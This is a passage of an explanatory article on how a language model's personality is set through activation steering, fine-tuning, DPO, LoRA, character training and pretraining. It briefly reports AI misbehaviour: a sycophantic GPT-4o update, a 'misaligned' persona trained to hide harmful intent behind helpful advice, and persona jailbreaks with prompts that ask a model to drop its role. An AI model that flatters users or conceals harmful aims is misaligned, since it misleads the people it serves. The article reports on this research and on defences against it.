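| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
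| Trained vector, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, a plain mean-difference vector performed much worse than the prompt. Training the vector and steering at every layer closed the gap. Setting the strength for each token helped a lot when steering at a single layer but made little difference when steering at all of them. Steering beat prompting most clearly on Qwen. Developers train models to avoid each of the three traits, so prompting may work less well for them than it would for warmth or candour.

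On AxBench, a benchmark of 500 varied concepts for each model, the per-token method scored 1.120 out of 2 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting and 0.602 for a LoRA adapter. Results were mixed for the percentage of formatting instructions followed. The best steering method alone did better than prompting on Gemma 2 2B (68.7 percent against 66.8) and Mistral 7B (69.2 against 61.8), but worse on Phi-3 (69.0 against 72.5) and Gemma 2 9B (71.9 against 85.7). Some of the instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector cannot specify. Combining a prompt with the single-layer per-token method raised the percentage on Gemma 2 9B to 93.1.

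This approach needs a prompt that already works, so the developer still has to find one. It frees the context space the prompt took up and lets the developer adjust its strength. Heyman and Vandeputte also cite theoretical work that treats prompts as small implicit updates to the weights.

### The Assistant Axis

Most steering pushes a model towards a trait, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used activations to keep a model close to its normal character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default assistant character lay close to the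 consultant end.

The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over all the roles. Tracking a model's position on this axis through a conversation takes one dot product per token. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77. A support assistant should therefore stay near the assistant end when a customer asks about the Basic plan, but might drift away when a customer is in distress.

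Drift matters because the further a role prompt had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, even though the two roles lay at a similar distance from the assistant.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

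h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum position along it. If τ is 5 and an activation's position is 3, the software adds 2v to raise it to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Capping therefore leaves ordinary replies mostly unchanged. A fixed bias cannot reproduce this effect, because the size of the correction depends on h.

Lu and colleagues applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so about a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. The reduction could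 be smaller on new prompts, because the researchers chose the layers and τ using results from the same prompts and tests.

Capping guarantees that an activation's position on the axis is at least τ immediately after the correction, but it reduces harmful replies only on average. The method suits a support assistant, which is already close to the default character, better than a game that needs a convincing pirate, because the cap would work against that role.

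### Adding trait vectors together

The support company wants its assistant to be both warm and candid. If each trait has its own vector, it can add the two:

h ← h + α₁v_warm + α₂v_candid.

This works best when the vectors are orthogonal, so that moving along one doesn't move the activation along the other. Suppose both have length one and the cosine between them is −0.5, because warm replies in the examples tended to avoid bad news. Adding two units of each then moves the activation only one unit along each, since each vector cancels half of the other's effect.

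In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arithmetic with vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised extraversion and agreeableness together. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. To avoid relying on self-description, the researchers turned questionnaire items into scenarios and had a judge model rate the replies. The vectors were only approximately orthogonal; those for nervousness and carelessness, for example, pointed in partly similar directions.

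Some traits hardly responded to their vectors. On a scale from 0 to 100, carelessness rose from 2.8 without steering to 96.2 at a strength of 2, but self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. Compassion started at 90.8, so it had little room to rise, and reached 97.1. The support company may find the same with warmth, because its model is probably already warm. A vector for candour would probably have a larger effect.

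Feng and colleagues also had the model choose its own vector strengths before each reply, based on the character it was playing and the situation. In one scenario, a local association invites an overwhelmed food truck owner to join. The unsteered reply politely thanks the association and explains the difficulty. The steered reply begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and sounds much more like someone under pressure. That was the aim here, but few companies would want a support assistant to sound that way.

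On an existing test called PersonalityBench, the method scored 9.60 and supervised fine-tuning scored 9.61. This near-tie is hard to reconcile with the weak results for mean-difference vectors in Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison. But the studies used different traits and tests, and Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods only at equal coherence.

### The same trait under another persona

Researchers usually build trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant, but a company that uses a system prompt will apply them to a model in a different role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* rebuilt the vectors under a range of prompted personas and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, was represented differently in each. These differences corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes could detect the trait.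 Developers most need steering and monitoring when the model moves away from its default character, but both may therefore get worse as it does.

Other evidence suggests that part of a vector carries over between personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe only on a model's default character to predict which of two tasks it would choose. They then steered Gemma 3 27B along the probe's direction under six persona prompts. Steering towards one task and away from the other moved the average chance of choosing the first from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, with an effect under every persona.

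The vector's wider effects still depended on the persona. In open-ended conversation, it made an evil persona more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the default assistant was. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the vector represents whatever the current persona values. A vector can therefore keep controlling a narrow choice while its effect on other behaviour changes with the persona.

The support company can reduce this problem by collecting its candid and flattering examples with its real system prompt. It would need to retest the vector after any substantial change to that prompt.

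### What the company still has to tune

The company can adjust the strength of steering, which it can't do with a system prompt. The vector takes up no context, and the software adds it with the same strength at turn 30 as at turn 1, though its effect can still vary over a conversation. In the long conversations that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a system prompt lasted better than either method they applied inside the model.

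To get this control, the company has to choose a layer, a direction, a strength and a set of examples. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, describe one procedure for the Big Five traits. They apply a very small push at each layer on neutral prompts, measure how much the next-token probabilities change, and keep the most responsive layer for each trait. During generation, they steer at that layer and, more lightly, at the layer that responds most to the current prompt. They check the direction separately, by steering both ways and comparing the replies with descriptions of the trait, because a responsive layer is not necessarily the one where the trait changes most.

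Bhandari and colleagues set the strength, α, as high as they can while keeping average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5. A company could use the same rule but would need to add minimum scores for relevance and accuracy.

The vector itself is a poor guide to how well it will work. Across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the trait score under steering (r = −0.045). With more examples, the model could be steered more strongly before its text broke down. The company therefore has to generate replies at several strengths and grade them, and repeat this when it changes models, because each model's activations are organised differently.

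## How does training write a personality into the weights?

Steering works only while the software keeps adding the vector. The support company can also fine-tune its downloaded model so that it is warm and candid by default, even with an empty system prompt. Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times. The software computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. It then computes gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The main methods differ in how they define the loss.

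### Imitating example replies

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example replies, and the loss is high when the model gives their tokens low probabilities:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ), summed over the tokens of the example.

Suppose an example reply to the customer with a team of twelve begins with "Unfortunately", and the model gives that word a probability of 12 percent. The word adds 2.1 to the loss, but only 0.5 if training raises its probability to 60 percent. The extra probability has to come from other openings, such as "Great".

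The company can use its existing system prompt to generate example replies. It keeps the good ones and removes the prompt from them before training. The model then learns to reply that way without the prompt.

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) used SFT to train ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for the high and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. Each version learned from 10,000 example dialogues. The researchers then asked the models questionnaire items as interview questions, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

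| Training | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the high end | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| None | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Towards the low end | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

Training could raise or lower every trait. As with prompting, traits that were already strong had little room to rise. Agreeableness gained less than half a point but could fall by almost three.

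As with steering vectors, unintended features of the examples, such as their length, carry over too.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a reward r(x, y) scores them, often with a reward model trained on human preferences. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can exploit the scorer's mistakes, just as best-of-n selection can. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

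r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the penalty lowers the reward by log 20, or about 3 points, for a reply that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the model's replies is the KL divergence from the reference model.

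The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the best, one can rewrite the objective for a given prompt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

BBox-Adapter approximates this same reweighting from outside the model, using the score g in place of r/β. Selection has to be repeated for every reply, whereas training stores an approximation of the result in the weights.

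Because exp(r/β) is greater than zero for any finite reward, training changes how likely replies are but not which replies are possible. Suppose the assistant flatters the customer in 10 percent of its replies to a question, flattering replies earn 5 points less than the others, and β = 1. The odds of flattery fall from 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, to 0.111 × e⁻⁵, or 0.00075, which is roughly 75 flattering replies in 100,000 conversations.

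The result depends on the starting point. If the assistant flatters 90 percent of the time on some other question, the same reward reduces that to 5.7 percent. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the reward gap, and would cut the original 10 percent to about 0.0005 percent, but it would also double the effect of any mistakes in the reward.

Building up a rare trait is harder than suppressing one. If one reply in a million is candid and candour earns 5 extra points, the ideal result is still only about 150 candid replies in a million. Actual training may do worse, because the model learns from replies it samples and might never sample a candid one. Starting with SFT helps because it makes the trait common enough to reward.

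An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how a flawed reward can distort a model's personality. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that OpenAI had tuned the update on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI's offline tests and trials with users had not caught the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. A penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far such an error can change the model, but it applies to changes toward warmth as well as flattery.

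### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A trained model and its reference thus imply a reward for every reply. When two replies answer the same question, log Z is the same for both and cancels out. DPO assumes that the probability of people preferring one reply to another follows the same kind of curve as an Elo rating, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference in reward. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the loss is

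L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The company would supply pairs of candid and flattering replies to the same question. Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the candid reply 20 times as likely and the flattering one one-twentieth as likely. The difference is then 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even when the candid reply becomes less likely, provided the flattering reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

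The developer has to choose β before training, but can adjust the strength of the result later. Zhu, Zhang and Wang combine the logits of the reference model and the trained model at each token:

new logit = reference logit + λ × (trained logit − reference logit).

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and λ = 2 gives roughly what training with half the β would have produced. To avoid keeping two full models, the researchers added one layer near the input and trained only that layer with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1 8B won 3.6 percent of comparisons at λ = 0, 24.4 percent at λ = 1 and 34.3 percent at λ = 2. Ordinary DPO on all layers won 26.2 percent.

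With the extra strength, Qwen 2.5 7B's score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 5.58 at λ = 2, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.2 to 65.5 percent. These results concern general helpfulness, so a company that wanted to adjust candour this way would have to test the method on candour.

### Training a small adapter

A full update of an 8-billion-parameter model changes every weight, and the software needs memory for gradients and other records as well as the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this cost. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only the adapter's narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

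W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 64, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 3 percent as many numbers as W.

LoRA stores and limits a change to the weights, and it works with SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO. After training, the company can permanently add the adapter's update, sBA, to W, so that the model runs as fast as before. It can instead store adapters separately and load one trained for a warm tone in support and another trained for a formal tone in contracts.

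### Open Character Training

Companies had been training characters into their assistants for some time before outside researchers had a public method to study. Maiya and colleagues published one, along with code, data and trained models, and applied it to instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers first wrote a constitution for each of eleven personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing, loving and misaligned. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements. One in the humorous constitution begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The flourishing persona is candid and puts humanity's interests first, so it comes closest to what the support company wants. The misaligned persona hides harmful intentions behind helpful-sounding advice, and the researchers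 included it to study how such a model behaves.

The next stage, distillation, used DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The smaller model answered the same questions without the constitution. DPO then trained the smaller model to favor the larger model's replies over its own. Some questions came from a general dataset. The researchers wrote others to bring out particular statements in the constitution, and had Llama 3.3 70B produce more like them.

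Because the student was never given the constitution, it learned to act in character without instructions. Maiya and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters using DPO with β = 0.1. They also added a small SFT term on the preferred replies to counteract DPO's tendency to make those replies less likely.

In the introspection stage, each distilled model generated its own training data. The researchers gave it ten prompts, such as a request for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and collected 1,000 answers to each. In one answer, the nonchalant Llama's name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Each model also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, with both speakers in character. The researchers then trained the model on all 12,000 transcripts with SFT.

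The transcripts were meant to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave open. They contain only what the distilled model could already write, but training on them can make a weakly learned manner more consistent. It can also reinforce the model's mistakes about the persona.

In the forced-choice test, training on the loving constitution made the three models' trait preferences more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The loving and flourishing constitutions both made arrogance less likely, but the flourishing one produced more concern with ethics and less sycophancy. A company that wants a model to be both warm and candid would have to account for that difference when writing its constitution.

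### Breaking character

Maiya and colleagues then tested how easily a prompt could make the model abandon each persona. They took 500 prompts from a dataset they had not used in training and appended one of eight instructions to each. One instruction was to drop any role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity". They then used the ModernBERT classifier to predict the persona from the reply.

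Models given their persona in a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained models scored highest on average, and adding introspection to distillation improved the results.

The test supports a claim about default behaviour better than a claim about resistance. The appended instruction contradicts a system prompt that assigns a role, so a prompted model that drops the role is obeying its user. A model trained to be sarcastic can follow the same instruction and stay sarcastic, because sarcasm is now its natural manner. None of the eight instructions came from a search for the wording most likely to succeed.

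In another test, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply of a conversation. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the second reply. The first reply makes the trained model more likely to return to ordinary assistant behaviour. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores for the second reply.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
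| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection helped all three models. This matters to a company that changes models mid-conversation, because the new model has to continue from replies it did not write. The improvement may reflect the format of the training data, since the self-conversations ran for ten turns while the distillation data were questions with single replies.

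The researchers also asked a judge model which of two in-character replies was more coherent. The table shows how often it chose the fully trained model, with standard errors.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Distillation only | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

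Training showed no clear advantage over prompting for Gemma, where the result was about one standard error above an even split. Maiya and colleagues suggest that Gemma already played prompted personas with less exaggeration than Llama and Qwen did. If so, some of the benefit of training Llama and Qwen came from reducing that exaggeration, and a better prompt might have achieved part of the same benefit.

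The researchers tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks and concluded that only the misaligned one caused notable losses. It lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9 percent, perhaps because its constitution calls for subtly wrong advice. Most changes under the flourishing and loving personas were small, and some scores rose. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent with the flourishing persona and 47.4 percent with the loving one. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The support company would want to know why a persona meant to tell hard truths did worse on that test.

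All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models. The measurements also come from other models rather than human raters. The classifier learned to recognise the personas from replies that the compared methods produced in the same study, before the instructions to break character. A high score therefore means that a reply still resembles the study's own examples of that persona, not that a customer would call it caring or candid.

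### Adding and subtracting weights

Sun, Baek and Kim trained their ten models mainly to extract the changes. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and added the difference back at different strengths:

φ = θ_trained − θ_original, and θ′ = θ_original + αφ.

With α = 1 this gives the trained model, and with α = 0.5 it makes half the change. The company could train once for candour and then choose how strongly to apply the change. The formula resembles the one for steering, with weights in place of activations.

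The researchers tried strengths (α) from 0.1 to 2.0. For each trait, the correlation between α and the questionnaire score was above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on the five-point scale, compared with only 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that amplified or suppressed individual neurons.

Combining traits was harder because different traits can change the same weight in opposite directions. When the researchers combined five personality vectors, the model followed instructions less well if their strengths totaled more than 2.0, so they limited each to 0.4. They also tried DaRE, which randomly discards half of each vector's changes and doubles the rest, to reduce these conflicts.

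With DaRE merging, the correlation between the intended and measured traits averaged 0.65 on the interview questionnaire, compared with 0.83 for a prompt describing the same combination. In short self-descriptions, scored by software that counts types of words, the correlations were 0.30 for merging and 0.29 for prompting. Changing the weights thus had no clear advantage over prompting for setting five traits at once.

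Sun, Baek and Kim also added the vectors to other models built on Llama 3.1 8B, including a Korean one and one that processes images, and concluded that the traits transferred. The models must share an architecture, because the subtraction matches each weight with its counterpart. They also need to come from the same base model for a change in the weights to be likely to have the same effect in both.

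A company could instead train one copy to be candid and another to be flattering, then use the difference between their weights. As with steering vectors, the subtraction would cancel much of what both copies learned, such as the names of the plans.

*Fusian* (2026) describes a way to control a trait's intensity more finely, using adapters saved at different points in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B towards a trait, saved a series of LoRA adapters as the trait developed, and scored each one with a test based on the Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that sorts people into personality categories. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that mixes the frozen adapters to match a requested intensity. The intensity setting is only as meaningful as the questionnaire used to score the adapters, and small differences in questionnaire scores are often noise.

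Lambert describes a different approach, which switches off weights instead of adding to them. The software runs a few hundred examples of a persona through the model and scores each weight by its size and the strength of the signal reaching it. It keeps the highest-scoring weights and disables the others. Changing persona means changing which weights are active. Lambert doubts that the method will work at larger scale, since disabling parts of a model may also remove abilities.

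### Starting in pretraining

All of these methods work on a model already trained on an enormous body of text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) moved part of the work into pretraining. They wanted the model to encounter the desired character throughout, so that post-training would only have to connect the assistant to it.

The researchers wrote a constitution of values and had another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write short first-person reflections on documents from the pretraining data. Each reflection commented on the text so far and cited relevant articles of the constitution. The researchers inserted one reflection at a random point in about 10 percent of the documents, after a special marker for the assistant. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55 percent of the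 training text.

The main experiment compared models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on reflections throughout pretraining, one on the same reflections only near the end, and one on none. Each then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in the desired character. This design separates the effect of the reflections' timing from that of their content.

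The researchers used two-option moral dilemmas to test whether the values carried over to new situations. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them, and 19 points less often than the model that received them late. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while the other two favoured learning and creativity.

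Early exposure had an advantage of only about 4 points over late exposure in a smaller experiment, with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues take the difference between the two experiments as a sign that early training matters more as models grow. But two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both are small by current standards. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks.

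Whether the reflections were in the first or third person also mattered. On questions about the constitution, smaller models trained with third-person reflections did little better than those trained with none. This fits Maiya and colleagues' choice of first-person statements, although neither study explains why the first person works better.

Post-training had to match the character from pretraining. When the researchers used the original answers from public datasets, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They also removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did, so some of what the assistant expressed had come from pretraining.

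Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training determines which persona the assistant adopts but cannot install values the model did not learn in pretraining, though their evidence supports a narrower claim. The main experiment used only SFT for post-training, and the researchers don't yet know whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. They also inferred the models' choices from the probabilities of the two options, because models this small often hedge when they write freely. A model that gives the honest option a higher probability might not argue for it in a conversation.

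The method adds little text to the pretraining data, but only a developer that trains a model from scratch can use it. The support company would have to choose among models whose developers had already used it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic introduced character training as a separate stage with Claude 3 in 2024. Lambert quotes an account of the process by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character. The developers write a list of traits, and the model generates questions people might ask that relate to each trait. It answers them, then ranks the answers by how well they express the trait. These rankings are used as training data in place of human ratings, though Anthropic's researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Maiya and colleagues' distillation stage is similar, except that the preferred answers come from a larger model.

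The company has since relied on longer descriptions. In late 2025, a researcher extracted passages of an unannounced document about Claude's character from a Claude model, and Anthropic then confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version, dates from January 2026 and lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic writes that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and is intended mainly for Claude to read, but warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

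On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes experiments that come closer to pretraining. To teach a base model about character, researchers trained it on synthetic documents, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is. They then trained it on a smaller set of chat transcripts to adapt it to conversation. Minder and colleagues' method divides training in a similar way but starts much earlier.

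OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and names people as its main audience. The Spec therefore does not reveal how OpenAI trains a personality. The company says that personality, safety limits and the expression of uncertainty often require different techniques. It also says that its models can depart from the Spec because training lags behind a new version, teaches something by accident or misses unusual situations, or because a model learns to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

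The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is based on five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company has been exploring new training methods to teach the values and plans to share results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

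OpenAI also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, and a model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that the cuts included sections on being curious and loving humanity, which Mowshowitz regards as more than style. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Lambert thinks the two companies' methods are converging, but points out that outsiders can't tell how hard either company works to make its models match its document.

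The new Spec lets a company that rents GPT largely set the model's warmth through its own instructions, but OpenAI supports candour more. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the support company would still have to send its 200 messages from mistaken customers and count how many the assistant corrects.

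## Can weights produce behaviour that no prompt can?

In principle, changing the weights can produce behaviour that no prompt can. Researchers have proved this for some tasks, such as predicting coin flips, in idealised models. The proofs apply less directly to personality, because a large model has already been trained on text by many warm and candid people, so a prompt may be enough to bring out those traits.

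The answer matters to the support company when its prompt falls short. The company can keep searching if a better prompt exists, but otherwise it has to train the model or accept the shortfall.

### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

The argument that prompts and weights are equivalent starts with a single layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer passes the result of its attention step to a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W.

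Let a be the attention output at some token when the model reads only the customer's question. With a system prompt in front, the output becomes a + δ, where δ is everything the prompt contributes at that token. The MLP then computes W(a + δ). Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether the layer could compute the same thing without the prompt if W became W + M. That requires

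(W + M)a = W(a + δ), and therefore Ma = Wδ.

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest entries, measured by their sum of squares, is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying M by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². M is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

Suppose a is (2, 1), the prompt adds δ = (1, 0), and W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). With the prompt, the layer computes W(3, 1) = (5, 1). The formula gives M the rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0), so without the prompt the edited layer computes (W + M)(2, 1), which is also (5, 1). The rest of the MLP receives the same input either way, so it produces the same output.

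Real transformers also have a skip connection that carries the attention output around the MLP, so a bias has to change along with W. Dherin and colleagues compare the bias change to a steering vector. They tested both changes together in a 10-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, and the outputs with the prompt and with the edited weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the basic result to every token position and to blocks with layer normalisation, for a single step of generation.

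### Where the equivalence stops

The edit M depends on a and δ, which change with the question. Suppose another question gives a = (1, 1), and the same prompt now adds δ = (0, 1). To match the prompt, the edit must add Wδ = (2, 1) to the layer's output, but the M from the first question adds only (0.6, 0). A prompt therefore acts like a new edit at every token, whereas trained weights stay the same. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed edit probably cannot reproduce a prompt exactly.

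A prompt is more flexible than a weight change in this respect, but it is also more restricted. Training can set M to any matrix, while a prompt can produce only edits of the form above, with a δ that comes from real text passing through the existing attention weights. If no text moves the attention output in a certain direction, no prompt can make the corresponding edit. The equation holds for any text and any weights, even those of an untrained model, so it isn't evidence that a prompt has taught the model anything useful.

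A fixed edit can still imitate a prompt well. Dherin and colleagues fitted one edit to as many as 100 questions at once in a one-layer model, and its error on new questions shrank as they fitted it to more questions. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) combines the token-by-token edits into reusable vectors and matrices that store an instruction permanently. It offers this as an explanation for why low-rank weight edits and steering with averaged differences work.

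*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tests the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 200 school mathematics problems. The unedited model solved 40.8 percent of them, or 59.0 percent when the prompt included "Let's think step by step." After a small edit to the weights, the model solved 59.1 percent without the phrase, and adding the phrase did not improve the result. In two of the four runs, the edit was a rank-one change to a single matrix. Putting sixteen worked solutions in the prompt gave a higher score, 67.4 percent.

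Ordinary training doesn't always produce such an edit. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) point out that a model can often draw logical conclusions from a fact in its prompt that it fails to draw after fine-tuning on the same fact. They first trained models so that a later training step would imitate the effect of a prompt, which recovered some of the difference and occasionally all of it. A training run can therefore fail to produce behaviour that the weights could represent, just as people can fail to find a good prompt.

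### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prompting with probability theory. They treat pretraining text as the output of many sources. An ideal predictor does not know which source it is reading, so it averages over all of them:

p(next | x) = Σ p(next | τ, x) × p(τ | x), summed over the sources τ.

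The weight on a source τ, p(τ | x), is proportional to p(τ), how common the source was in pretraining, times p(x | τ), how well it explains the text so far, x. A prompt can change only p(τ | x), by supplying evidence about the source. If the target is a single source from pretraining, a long enough sample of its typical text will make the predictor nearly certain that the text comes from that source.

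Prompting may fail when the target is a mixture of sources, or when it is a source unlike any in pretraining. Coin flips show both problems. Suppose every pretraining sequence comes from a different coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the best estimate of the chance of another head is

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

The target is an even mix of two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and one with 0.8. Someone picks a coin at random and keeps flipping it. After one head, the probability that it is the 0.8 coin is 0.8, so the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads, the coin is almost certainly the 0.8 one, and the chance of another head rises to about 0.80.

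In this setting, a prompt is a prefix of coin flips placed before the real ones. The table shows the predicted chance of heads.

| Predictor | Before any flip | After one head | After ten heads | After one tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target mix | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Pretrained, no prefix | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Pretrained, prefix HHTT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
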